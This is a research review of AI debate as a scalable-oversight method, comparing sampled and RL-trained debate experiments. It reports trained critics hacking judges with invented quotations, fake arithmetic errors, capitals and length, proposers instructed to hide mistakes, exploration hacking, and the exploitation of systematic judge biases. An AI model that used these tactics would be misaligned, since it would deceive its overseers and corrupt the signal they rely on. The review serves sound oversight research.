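The judge in these examples could reason at length, which explains part of debate's success. Its task was also harder than finding a flaw in an argument, because it was told to decide whether the final answer was correct. A proposer can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, which led Elasky's team to drop mathematics. A judge that finds a flaw may therefore still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong.

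### An extra round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work through most problems by itself.

The weakened judge was easier to hack in every protocol, but a longer debate helped. MCC was most stable when the proposer could rebut the critique, less stable with a critique alone, and least stable without a critic. Proposer accuracy was also highest with a rebuttal and lowest without a critic. A proposer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit.

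MCC started lower with the weakened judge and a rebuttal than with the normal judge and a critique, but it declined at about the same rate in both setups. A less accurate judge still slows learning, but the researchers took this result to suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

The critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. The proposer's rebuttals also used capitals and accusations. Yet after reading both sides, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

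In one such debate, the proposer had correctly solved xʸ = yˣ with y = ¾x. The critic named no error but urged the judge to examine a derivative carefully. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution in a few sentences. The judge, who could hardly check anything, learned from the rebuttal that the critic's warning had no substance.

### Training overrode the instructions

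In the default prompt, the critic was an "Honest Broker", instructed to confirm correct solutions and attack only errors that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but almost never did later, because its reward fell whenever the judge accepted a solution.

Under an alternative prompt, the critic had to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. This result supports Wells and colleagues' earlier suspicion that prompts might affect only the start of training.

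The same thing happened when the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution contained the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

In another early example, the proposer had to find the smallest number n such that n and its rounded-down square root, cube root and so on, up to its eighth root, are all different. Its calculations ruled out every case it tried, but it answered 1024 anyway. The correct answer is 4096. The judge first miscalculated the eighth root of 1024 and claimed that 1024 was the known answer. It then found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and rejected the solution.

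As training continued, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with the normal prompt, both with and without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. With the normal judge, debate again prevented much of the hacking that later appeared in the single-player baseline.

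With the weakened judge, the single-player baseline started hacking later when it had the misleading prompt. Kenton and colleagues think it spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the prompt. By then it was earning high rewards, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

The team also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. RL did not stop this critic from inventing arithmetic errors. The judge often believed it, and MCC was worse than with a normal critic. But the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same, so this was another case in which worse verdicts still rewarded correct solutions.

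These were mild tests of misalignment, because a model that has been instructed to deceive can stop deceiving as soon as doing so brings more reward. Kenton and colleagues did not test a model that had acquired deceptive behaviour through training, and left this to future work.

### Without limits, the critic hacked the judge

Debate produced these benefits only with word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to accept longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. One would expect this if the judge rejects nearly everything, since correct solutions no longer receive noticeably more reward than wrong ones.

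Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the developer restricts the players. Their word limits worked up to 150 words, the highest they tested, though at 150 the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so these limits also prevent players from explaining them fully.

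The critic has an advantage even with a word limit, because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer must write one that withstands any attack. The DeepMind team sees some value in this advantage because it forces the proposer to write very convincing solutions. But the trained critics relied on bold type, capitals and claims of a "catastrophic" flaw, which suggests they were still exploiting the judge to some extent.

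The team tried other ways to prevent hacking, with less success. In one, the judge compared two solutions from the same model and chose the better one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than in the baseline, because the comparison made training more efficient at optimizing for the judge's preferences without making the judge better at recognizing correct answers. In another, the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because following the format took effort away from solving the problem.

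Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the single-player baseline, and some did worse. Kenton and colleagues infer that the critic must train alongside the proposer. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, by contrast, an unoptimized critic did about as well as an optimized one. Kenton and colleagues mention their preliminary runs only briefly and don't give learning curves or the number of runs, so this result is much weaker evidence than the main comparison.

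### Rewarding critics for being right

Since word limits do not make the critic honest, the DeepMind team also tested what the critic could learn from known answers. They fixed the solutions and trained only the critic. It learned to identify whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

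The critic could therefore recognize many errors but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may rarely have changed its first impression. The task also differed from ordinary debate because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Even so, the result suggests that a better-informed critic would not necessarily lead to better verdicts.

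*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to propose one specific check that it expects a generator's output to fail, such as a test case for a program. An outside validator runs the check. The critic earns reward only if the output fails, and the generator earns reward when the critic cannot find such a failure. This gives the critic a reason to be honest, because baseless criticism earns nothing, however emphatic it is. But the method needs a validator that can confirm individual flaws, and no such validator exists for many of the tasks that debate is meant for.

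### Why the two experiments came out differently

Wells's team reported worsening judge hacking under debate, and Kenton's team reported less hacking than without debate. Their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder half of an older benchmark, largely solved at the start | Contest problems with room for improvement |
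| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Much longer |
| Visible critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Main measure of the judge | Accuracy | MCC |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize that the Qwen model had largely mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training. They think this is why Wells's team artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The proposer could then improve partly by learning to fit solutions it already knew within that limit.

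A proposer that is usually right also leaves the critic few errors to find. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only wrong ones can win at most 10% of its debates. To win more, it has to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiment, usually at least a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so honest criticism could win more often. Longer private reasoning also gave the critic a better chance of finding the errors.

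The limits on visible text may matter even more. At a typical 0.75 words per token, 768 tokens are nearly 600 words, about four times the longest critique that Kenton's team allowed. When Kenton's team removed its limits, its critic came to dominate the game, as the critic in Wells's experiment did. The choice of judge matters too. Wells's critic misled the stronger Qwen judge more slowly than the Llama judge, and Kenton's weakened judge was easier to hack than the normal one. Neither team reports separately varying problem difficulty or the length of the debaters' private reasoning.

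Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. A judge that becomes harsh towards all solutions can lose almost half its accuracy while its MCC falls much less, as in the invented example. The two teams also used different baselines. Kenton's single-player baseline collapsed, which made debate look protective. In Wells's experiment, accuracy rose even under consultancy, so debate had no collapse to prevent.

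Carro and colleagues, who discuss both experiments, consider debate promising as a training method but describe the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

### A debate model that hardly changed

A third experiment, in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), is much less informative about trained debate because training barely changed the prover, the model that splits a claim into smaller claims. In the protocol, an estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and the prover then pursues one whose probability it disputes. Guan and Hou trained a model with only 1 billion parameters on QuALITY for up to 100 iterations and updated the prover in every fifth one, so it received at most 20 updates. The prover's KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, its average reward was mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Runs with models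 of 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear learning. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what RL can learn, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations.

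## Whether inference-only results predict trained debate

In the online discussion of the 2024 paper by Khan's team, a reader said they had expected "more persuasive" debaters to mean debaters trained against the judge, and thought that results from sampling alone would generalize much less far. Akbir Khan disagreed, calling best-of-N "a really good approximation of what happens under RL-finetuning". The reader replied that best-of-N was still weak optimization, applied only after the models had been trained. One of the researchers said that selection by the judge reasonably approximates a moderate amount of RL, but that real training could optimize the debaters much more strongly.

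In the discussion, a member of the team also predicted that human debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try strange adversarial strategies. The team member would not have been surprised if the main result, the link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy, no longer held in that case.

Khan's approximation is useful for debate research only if selecting among sampled arguments favours the same arguments as training, and favours them strongly enough. The original model must already produce the behaviour that matters. Effects that appear when arguments are selected separately for each question must persist when one set of weights is used for every question. Researchers must also measure something that training changes.

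### Favouring the same arguments

On a single question, best-of-N and RL both make the arguments that the judge prefers more likely relative to the others, but they differ in how selective they are. Best-of-10 multiplies an argument's probability by 10u⁹, where u is the fraction of the model's samples that the judge ranks below it. This factor exceeds 1 only when u is above 0.77, so only the top 23% of arguments become more likely. A plain RL update makes every argument with an above-average reward more likely.

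This agreement depends on using the same scores in both cases. The 2024 selection methods did not account for the opponent's actual reply, so they could favour an argument that loses to a real rebuttal and that training would make less likely. Arcadia Alignment's tree avoids most of this problem, but its critic never changes, so it shows only the direction training would take at first.

### Pushing far enough

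Arcadia Alignment considers its selection strong enough to be informative, and the tree has plenty of samples. In Wells and colleagues' training run, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after 50 steps, by which time the models had played about 25,600 debates. Arcadia's tree contains about twice as many debates for a single problem.

In training, each update changes the critic that produces the next debates. By step 50, the critic had already been updated 49 times, whereas every debate in the tree came from one fixed model.

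If a problem appears under selection, as one did with Arcadia's proposer on programming tasks, there is good reason to expect it in training. Selection pressure may also be too weak to expose a problem, which could explain why none appeared with the critic.

### What the original model already says

The proposer in Google DeepMind's single-player runs learned to write invented reviews into nearly all its solutions. Arcadia sampled 1,400 solutions, 50 to each of 28 problems. If the untrained model had invented reviews in one of every 1,000 solutions, a study of that size would contain only about one or two examples. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would almost certainly contain none.

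The tree's rules make some other tactics impossible. The critic in Wells's experiment learned to agree with a solution in its first speech and condemn it in its last. Arcadia's critic speaks only once and is not allowed to agree, so it could not use this tactic, however many samples were drawn.

Any language model can produce harsh, baseless criticism, but Elasky and colleagues found that their prompted critics erred mostly by agreeing with wrong solutions. The trained critics of 2026 made the opposite error and attacked nearly everything. Anyone who judged the danger from typical transcripts of prompted critics would have worried about leniency. Selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's confidence would have given a better warning, because a critic that agrees with the proposer can rarely win.

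### From single questions to shared weights

Selection works on one problem at a time, while a trained model has to apply what it has learned to new problems. Selection experiments therefore overestimate some effects and cannot detect others.

Kenton and colleagues found in their 2026 training runs that the ability to please a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Selection therefore probably underestimates judge hacking relative to real improvement.

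Selection cannot show good habits spreading either. NYU's trained debaters quoted far more than before, even from stories they had never seen.

### Measuring what training changes

Most inference-only experiments measure judge accuracy, which can fall during training even as the proposer improves. Their results therefore help predict how accurate the verdicts will be after training, but only indirectly how good the trained model will be.

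Elasky and colleagues come closer by treating verdicts as reward labels, but their labels come from the start of training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of debate comes during training, when the critic slows the judge's decline. A test on untrained models can measure how good a judge is at the start, but not how quickly it will deteriorate.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares the main inference-only findings with what happened when researchers trained debaters.

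| Finding without training | Result with training | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone can favour wrong ones that look right | In DeepMind's runs without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell | Yes, though accuracy did not fall in Wells's experiment |
| Adding a critic reduces this overfitting | With a trained critic, accuracy stayed near its peak | Yes, with word limits on the critic |
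| With assigned sides, more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate | Training NYU's debaters raised judge accuracy | Yes, on the same reading test |
| The same link, extended to open-ended problems | Wells's trained critic made the judge less accurate | No |
| A static critic works about as well as an optimized one | Fixed critics did no better than no critic in DeepMind's preliminary runs | No, but on thin evidence |
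| Rebuttals change few verdicts, though they helped on some tasks in the tree | An extra round helped a weakened judge but not a normal one | Partly |
| Critics told to be accurate seldom invent errors | Critics stopped conceding, whatever their instructions | No |

The successful predictions were fairly safe. Gao and colleagues had shown in 2022 that optimizing against an imperfect scorer eventually lowers quality, so few researchers would have expected an unaided judge to withstand long training. It was less obvious that a critic would help, and that result is the strongest evidence for testing protocols by selection first. But the tree results did not show that the critic would need a word limit, because the tree's critics wrote one to three paragraphs, as instructed, and had no chance to learn that longer critiques win.

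None of these rows compares selection and training with the same models, problems and protocol. The row for assigned sides comes closest, because Khan's team and the NYU team both used stories from QuALITY, but Khan's main debater was GPT-4-Turbo and NYU's was a model with 8 billion parameters.

Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment at Anthropic allows a matched comparison because it applied both RL and best-of-N to versions of Claude 2 on the same questions. Both methods made debaters more persuasive, and neither clearly changed judge accuracy. This supports Khan's approximation for up to 50 steps of RL with assigned sides, but provides little evidence about longer training or a proposer that can change its answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found similar reward hacking under selection and self-play training, but it used different tasks and no critic. Arcadia Alignment's planned comparison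 of its tree with full training runs does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

There are so few matched comparisons that any mismatch in the table may be due to differences in models, judges, tasks or prompts. The explanations below are therefore more tentative than the results.

### The conflict over static critics

In Arcadia's tree, choosing the most damaging critiques produced no detectable improvement over ordinary critiques. Kenton and colleagues concluded from their preliminary runs that training the critic together with the proposer is essential.

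One explanation is that the tree optimized the proposer too little. The proposer may need many updates to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, and the critic cannot then adapt. Arcadia's accuracy curves began to bend downwards at the highest levels of proposer optimization, which could be an early sign of this. If the explanation is right, a proposer trained against a fixed critic should improve at first and decline later. Nobody outside DeepMind's team can check this without learning curves for its runs.

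The critics may also have differed in ability. Arcadia used the same model as proposer and critic. Kenton's team describes its fixed critics only as frozen models reached through an API, which suggests that they were separate from the model in training. If so, the proposer could have become more capable than its critics as it improved. Elasky's results suggest that a critic helps only when it can classify solutions better than the judge, and it is unclear whether these critics could.

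A third difference, in the critic's instructions, may matter more than the other two. Arcadia forbade its critic to concede, while DeepMind by default told its critic to confirm correct solutions. A critic told to do this will sometimes confirm wrong solutions too, as Elasky's critics did. The judge then sees a second model endorse a mistake, and the proposer earns reward for solutions the critic approves. A fixed critic of this kind could easily be worse than no critic. Training removes the problem because the critic loses reward by agreeing with the proposer.

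On this account, both teams could be right. DeepMind's critic would have improved partly by learning not to concede, while Arcadia's critic refused to concede from the start. The DeepMind critic improved mainly during the first quarter of training, which fits this account because refusing to concede should be easy to learn. But a critic that was getting better at finding errors could show the same pattern. The account also assumes that the frozen critics had the default instructions, which the paper does not specify. Training a proposer against a frozen copy of itself that must always attack would test the account directly, but neither team reports doing this.

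DeepMind's critic could also use hidden reasoning before writing, while Arcadia's could not, so the null result in the tree may come from how Arcadia ran its critic.

### When an extra round helps

In these experiments, rebuttals helped judges that had little or no room to reason, but did little or nothing for judges that could reason before deciding. Elasky's judges could reason first, and the speeches after the first critique hardly improved their verdicts. DeepMind's normal judge could also reason at length, and an extra round did not help it. Arcadia's judge answered with one word, and a rebuttal raised proposer accuracy on two of three tasks. An extra round also helped DeepMind's weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its response.

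A plausible common cause is that a judge who cannot check a criticism needs someone else to check it, but two results fit this explanation poorly. Arcadia found much the same pattern on programming problems when it allowed its judge to reason. The smallest judge in Elasky's experiment, with 4 billion parameters, changed many verdicts during the debate without becoming more accurate.

Debate may also become useful only once judges pass some minimum level of capability, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits to Irving and Askell. The rebuttal may not help a judge who is too weak to use it or strong enough not to need it.

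Rebuttals also matter more after training because they are most useful when the critique is false, and trained critics make many more false criticisms than prompted ones. Against the weakened judge, DeepMind's critic invented quotations from the solution, which the proposer could deny. An experiment with mostly honest critics will therefore tend to underestimate the value of an extra round after training.

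### Persuasive habits that cancel out

Khan's result held under training when debaters defended assigned answers, but the link between debater skill and judge accuracy did not hold in Wells's experiment. The different structures of the two games explain this better than more training alone does.

When two debaters are each assigned an answer to defend, they have the same role and usually the same weights. If the model learns that confident language impresses the judge, it uses that language for both the true answer and the false one, so the two effects roughly cancel and leave the difference in evidence. A proposer and a critic have different roles, so the critic can learn a habit that the proposer cannot match.

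Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The critic then learns a tone that divides the odds of acceptance by ten, so the judge accepts only 29% of correct solutions and 6% of wrong ones. If the critic's opponent could use an equally effective tone to raise the odds, the rates would return to 80% and 40%.

In the reading experiments, software also checked every quotation from the story, so a debater could not win by making up evidence. The mathematics experiments had no such check, so DeepMind's critic could misquote the solution, though the judge had the text.

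The failures in Khan and colleagues' human experiment help explain why skill improved accuracy there. Besides the failures involving poor quotations, there were debates in which the debater with the true answer did not adequately answer the opponent's arguments (26% of failures). Better debaters make both mistakes less often. But in 25% of failures, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence. Greater skill on the honest side does less to prevent these errors, and a skilled dishonest debater might learn to exploit them.

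Khan's finding is thus a reasonable guide to training when honest debaters still have obvious mistakes to correct, both sides have equal opportunities, and the rules prevent fabricated evidence. Wells's setup met all three conditions less fully. Its proposer was already right most of the time, and its critic spoke last.

### Instructions that lost their effect

Training erased the effect of DeepMind's "Honest Broker" prompt on the critic. The earlier inference-only experiments failed to predict this partly because they applied too little pressure. But inference-only and trained results would differ at any scale, because training replaces the behavior a prompt produces with the behavior the reward favors.

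Training may erase the effect of a prompt, which limits what prompted experiments can establish. Choosing the better of two critic prompts matters for anyone who will use the critic without further training, but may make no difference once the critic is trained. The proposers that DeepMind told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore their instructions.

An experiment that selected among sampled outputs could have predicted both changes. Among ten critiques from an honest critic, the one that most lowers the judge's confidence will rarely be a concession. Among ten solutions from a deceptive proposer, the judge will often prefer one in which the model did not try to deceive. The failure to predict these changes therefore applies only to prompting without selection.

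### Errors a debater can steer towards

Theoretical work on judge errors is another way to predict the results of training. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argued that a judge's systematic errors make debate exploitable because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. According to Carro and colleagues, a later paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

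The danger comes from how debate saves effort. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that debate stands in for a computation too large to run in full, typically a tree of smaller questions with human judgments at the ends of its branches. The judge sees only the few questions the debaters raise, so the judge's average accuracy over the whole tree may not be the relevant measure.

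Suppose a correct solution has 200 steps, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, always the same ones. A critic that attacks one step at random wins 1% of its debates against correct solutions. With best-of-10, it finds a step that the judge wrongly rejects about 10% of the time. But about 87% of such solutions contain at least one of these steps, so a critic that could recognize them could win about 87% of its debates.

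The theory suggests that training will teach debaters to exploit errors that the judge repeats in the same form on many problems. Purely random errors are much less useful, because an argument that benefits from one will not reliably benefit again. The tactics that appeared in training fit this prediction, since long critiques, emphatic language and invented endorsements all work regardless of the problem.

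In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind in people. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, they rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which relies on people being influenced by what they hear first. Each of 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story.

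The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (p = 0.002), whether or not that side was right. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but no single technique had a statistically significant effect. DeepMind's critic also learned to exploit a model judge through length when it had no word limit.

These debates probably overstate the problem in one respect, because Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to padding. Trained debaters might learn to do so, and in a symmetrical debate both sides would use the techniques anyway. The debates may understate the problem in another respect, because the researchers chose the techniques in advance, while a trained debater would keep whichever ones worked best on its particular judge. The team did apply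 a light form of selection, keeping a rewritten debate only if it shifted at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The debates that passed this test also shifted people, so selecting debates by their effect on model judges can produce arguments that influence human judges.

### What a jury would change

Voudouris proposes having a jury judge the debate, and expects this to help only when the jurors' errors are fairly independent. If each of seven jurors has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right 71% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40% on some kind of question, the majority is right on only 29% of those questions, which is worse than using a single juror. A debater facing a jury would therefore gain much more from a weakness that most jurors share than from one that only a single juror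 has.

Carro and colleagues tested juries with prompted debaters. When they weighted three people's votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). They also tested juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with assigned beliefs. Under majority voting, increasing these juries from three to seven members raised final accuracy from 53.8% to 56.3%, which was not statistically significant. Discussion among seven varied jurors raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but discussion did not help seven copies of the same model. The varied jurors differed in both model and assigned persona, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

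The debaters in these tests argued for fixed statements and never adapted to the jury. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern average performance, while Voudouris and co-authors think it is crucial to consider the worst case over the claims a debater could reach. DeepMind's reward already averaged eight votes from the same model. This reduced the judge's random error, but the proposer could still exploit the model's consistent errors.

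## What can be tested without training a model

Researchers outside the large AI companies can send prompts to the strongest models but usually can't train them, which limits the questions about debate they can answer.

| Access | Questions a researcher can answer |
|---|---|
| Text from a hosted model | Does the critic recognize errors better than the judge? Does the judge check the critic's claims? How accurate are people after a debate? |
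| Text, plus a judge's token probabilities | Does accuracy rise or fall as selection by the judge's score gets stronger? |
| An open model that the researcher can train | Do debaters learn habits that work on every question? Do the judge's verdicts stay informative over hundreds of updates? |
| A frontier model that the researcher can train | Do the same answers hold for the models that most need oversight? |

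### Three kinds of experiment

Wells and colleagues tried to learn what they could from sampling before training any models, because RL is expensive. They distinguish three kinds of inference-only experiment.

The simplest test is to run debates with the untrained model and calculate statistics, such as how often the judge is right and how closely the proposer's reward follows correctness. These statistics indicate which way the first updates would push the model. Wells and colleagues relied mainly on this test and found it very helpful for improving the debaters' and judge's prompts. But they expect the order of turns and the rule for assigning rewards to shape training for longer than the prompts do. The test may therefore be most useful for improving the prompts, even though they may matter least by the end of training.

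Another approach is to sample many debates on each problem and give more weight to those that earned more reward, using either best-of-N or the exponential formula for RL with a KL penalty. This approximates several updates instead of one, but the estimates become noisy when high rewards are rare. Suppose 49 of 50 solutions earn 0.5 and one earns 1.0. With β = 0.1, the formula gives the highest-reward solution e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of each other solution, or 75% of the total weight. The estimated accuracy then depends mostly on whether that solution is correct, and another 50 samples might contain no solution that earns 1.0. Wells and colleagues did not get to this approach, but Arcadia Alignment later used it for its tree.

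Some experiments let the model adapt without changing its weights. Researchers can optimize a debater's prompt for winning, or use in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model reads its earlier attempts and their rewards before it tries again. When Wells and colleagues tried in-context reinforcement learning, the debaters openly reasoned about how to persuade the judge. The team thought this looked different from what RL training would produce, and turned to building its training code instead.

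That difference could sometimes be useful, because a model that reasons about its judge may think of a trick that it would almost never produce by default and that best-of-N would miss. But it may also overlook an ordinary habit that RL would pick up, such as a slightly firmer tone. A trick that fools the judge reveals a weakness, but the judge may have many weaknesses even if the model finds none.

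### An audit of a hosted model

An outsider with a hosted debater, a weaker judge and some labelled problems can check several things before anyone trains on a debate protocol. The first is whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, which Elasky's team identified as a necessary condition. To test this, the outsider asks both models whether each solution is correct, without showing the judge the critique, and compares their macro-F1 scores.

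The auditor should settle the judge's prompt first. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen pairing's judge scored 66.1% from the solution alone with the original prompt and 74.6% with a simpler one. This change alone roughly halved the critic's 19-point lead. The auditor also needs enough problems, since about a hundred can reveal a large benefit from debate but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pairing's gain from debate ran from 6 to 23 points with 120 logic puzzles, while the larger Qwen pairing's ran from 10.5 to 18 points with 976 programs.

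Next, the auditor checks whether correct solutions get more reward than wrong ones to the same problem. The correlation between reward and correctness across all problems can be positive even when they don't. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to every solution of an easy problem, where 90% are correct, and 0.3 to every solution of a hard one, where 30% are correct. With equal numbers of solutions to each problem, the correlation is 0.61. But an RL algorithm that compares solutions to the same problem would learn nothing, because those solutions all get the same reward.

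For debates with assigned answers, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure called the agent score difference:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_F is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29, so the model does better by telling the truth. The two probabilities come from separate conversations and need not add up to one, so the measure can be used to compare debate with consultancy or with a judge who hears no arguments.

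One experiment tested the method on 100 school mathematics problems and gave only the debaters a calculator. The judge scored highest with debate, and scored lower with consultancy than with no arguments at all. The code is available as a Python library. The method assumes that a model told to defend a wrong answer behaves much like one that wants to deceive.

The auditor can then increase the selection pressure by sampling perhaps 50 solutions to each problem, scoring them with the judge after one or more critiques, and calculating accuracy and average score for best-of-1, best-of-5, best-of-10 and so on. A score that keeps rising while accuracy falls is a warning sign.

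This step needs finely graded scores, which come from token probabilities that many hosted models do not provide. Arcadia Alignment used hosted debaters but only judges with public weights. Averaging repeated verdicts from a hosted judge is a poor substitute. If the true chance of acceptance is 50%, an average of eight verdicts has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and reducing that to five points takes 100 verdicts. For 50 critiques of each of 50 solutions, 100 verdicts per critique would require 250,000 calls to the judge for one problem.

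Finally, the auditor reads the judge's responses to see whether it checks claims or only repeats them. Elasky and colleagues used a questionnaire that asked, for instance, whether the judge had worked anything out itself and whether it had cited the debaters. For programs, they sampled about 20 transcripts for each combination of right or wrong solution and right or wrong verdict. Their estimated rates of checking have margins of error of 10 to 13 points, which is precise enough to show that the gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% under consultancy to 16% after a single critique, but not to distinguish judges that score 91% and 98%.

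Reading the judge's responses may not show whether it verifies the critic's objections, because a response can contain a worked check that had no influence on the verdict. In another version of their post, Elasky and colleagues suggest that the judge is probably rubber-stamping a critic that classifies better, even though the judge's prompt tells it to verify. A more direct test would be to attach false objections to correct solutions and see how often the judge rejects the objections. The auditor should also try a judge from a different model family than the critic, since related models may share blind spots.

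The training runs of 2026 made such tests easier to design by producing tactics that an auditor can copy. The models that Kenton and colleagues trained invented quotations, made accusations in capital letters and wrote endorsements in the judge's voice. An auditor can add these to transcripts and measure how far a new judge's verdicts move. A judge that fails this test will probably be exploited during training, but passing shows only that it resists known tactics.

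### Questions that need training

Copying known tactics can show whether a habit would work on every question, but neither copying nor selection can show whether a debater would learn that habit through training.

Not seeing a rare tactic in samples is also weak evidence that the model never uses it. If a tactic never appears in 50,000 independent debates, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3 in 50,000. At that rate, the tactic would appear about three times in a training run of 51,200 debates even if training didn't make it more common, and that may be enough for RL to reinforce it.

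An audit also can't show how quickly the judge will deteriorate under training, or whether models will keep to the roles they were prompted to play. DeepMind's proposers soon stopped following an instruction to give wrong answers. A model that had learned to lie because lying was rewarded might also lie much better than one instructed to.

### The premises of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest and keeps training it while it works. The researchers say the argument is not yet strong. It rests on four premises, and experiments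 without training can test only parts of it.

| Premise | Main evidence required | Testable without training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play | Proof that efficient strategies exist; signs that training has converged; evidence that the model is not avoiding strategies that would win | Hardly |
| Debaters near optimal play are rarely wrong | Proofs about the protocol; trial debates that show few systematic errors by human judges | The part about judges |
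| The error rate stays low during use | Correctly configured training throughout deployment | No |
| A small number of errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of what the agent could do in its setting | Yes, but not through debate experiments |

The main obstacle to the first premise is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues list several early ideas for ruling this out, including one based on best-of-n sampling from a trusted model. If the samples show that more search would bring higher rewards, they set a minimum for what a training run should achieve. An outsider could calculate that minimum, but checking whether the trained model reaches it requires access to that model.

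Outsiders can do more to test the second premise. Buhl and colleagues propose measuring judges' systematic errors in trial debates, and the human experiments by Carro and colleagues are close to what they describe. Carro's team tested whether a debate corrected people's views on both the debated claim and a related one. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy on the related claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro's team counts this as a benefit that transfers, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the increase may well be due to chance.

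Even a clear result would only partly support the premise. Experiments with untrained debaters show how people respond to ordinary arguments, not to the arguments debaters would discover through training. Results from questions with known answers may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. Nobody has established how much systematic error would be acceptable.

A developer would also need a model to imitate the human judges, because people can't read every debate in a training run. Outsiders can test how well a model does this by giving people and models the same transcripts. In Carro's experiments, debate corrected many people but had mixed effects on models, so an off-the-shelf model may imitate human judges poorly.

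Buhl and colleagues also assume in their safety case that slight errors in the judgments at the ends of a debate's branches do not change the final answer, but they give no evidence for this. Researchers could test the assumption on small problems without training a model, by expanding every branch, altering some judgments and checking whether the answer changes. Elasky and colleagues present their experiment as a test of one narrow prerequisite for such a safety case, namely that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers.

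### What sampling and training cost

Sampling can cost more than training. Running Arcadia Alignment's full tree on one problem cost more than Wells and colleagues estimated for a complete training run.

| | Sampled tree | RL run of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | 1 | 64 per step |
| Debates | 50,000 | 51,200 |
| Approximate cost | $500, plus $3 for the judge | $250 |

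The cost estimate for RL assumes that every turn reaches its limit of 768 tokens. Each step then uses about 5 million tokens of input, 2 million of generated text and 4 million for updating the weights. At $0.12, $0.30 and $0.36 per million, a step costs roughly $2.50.

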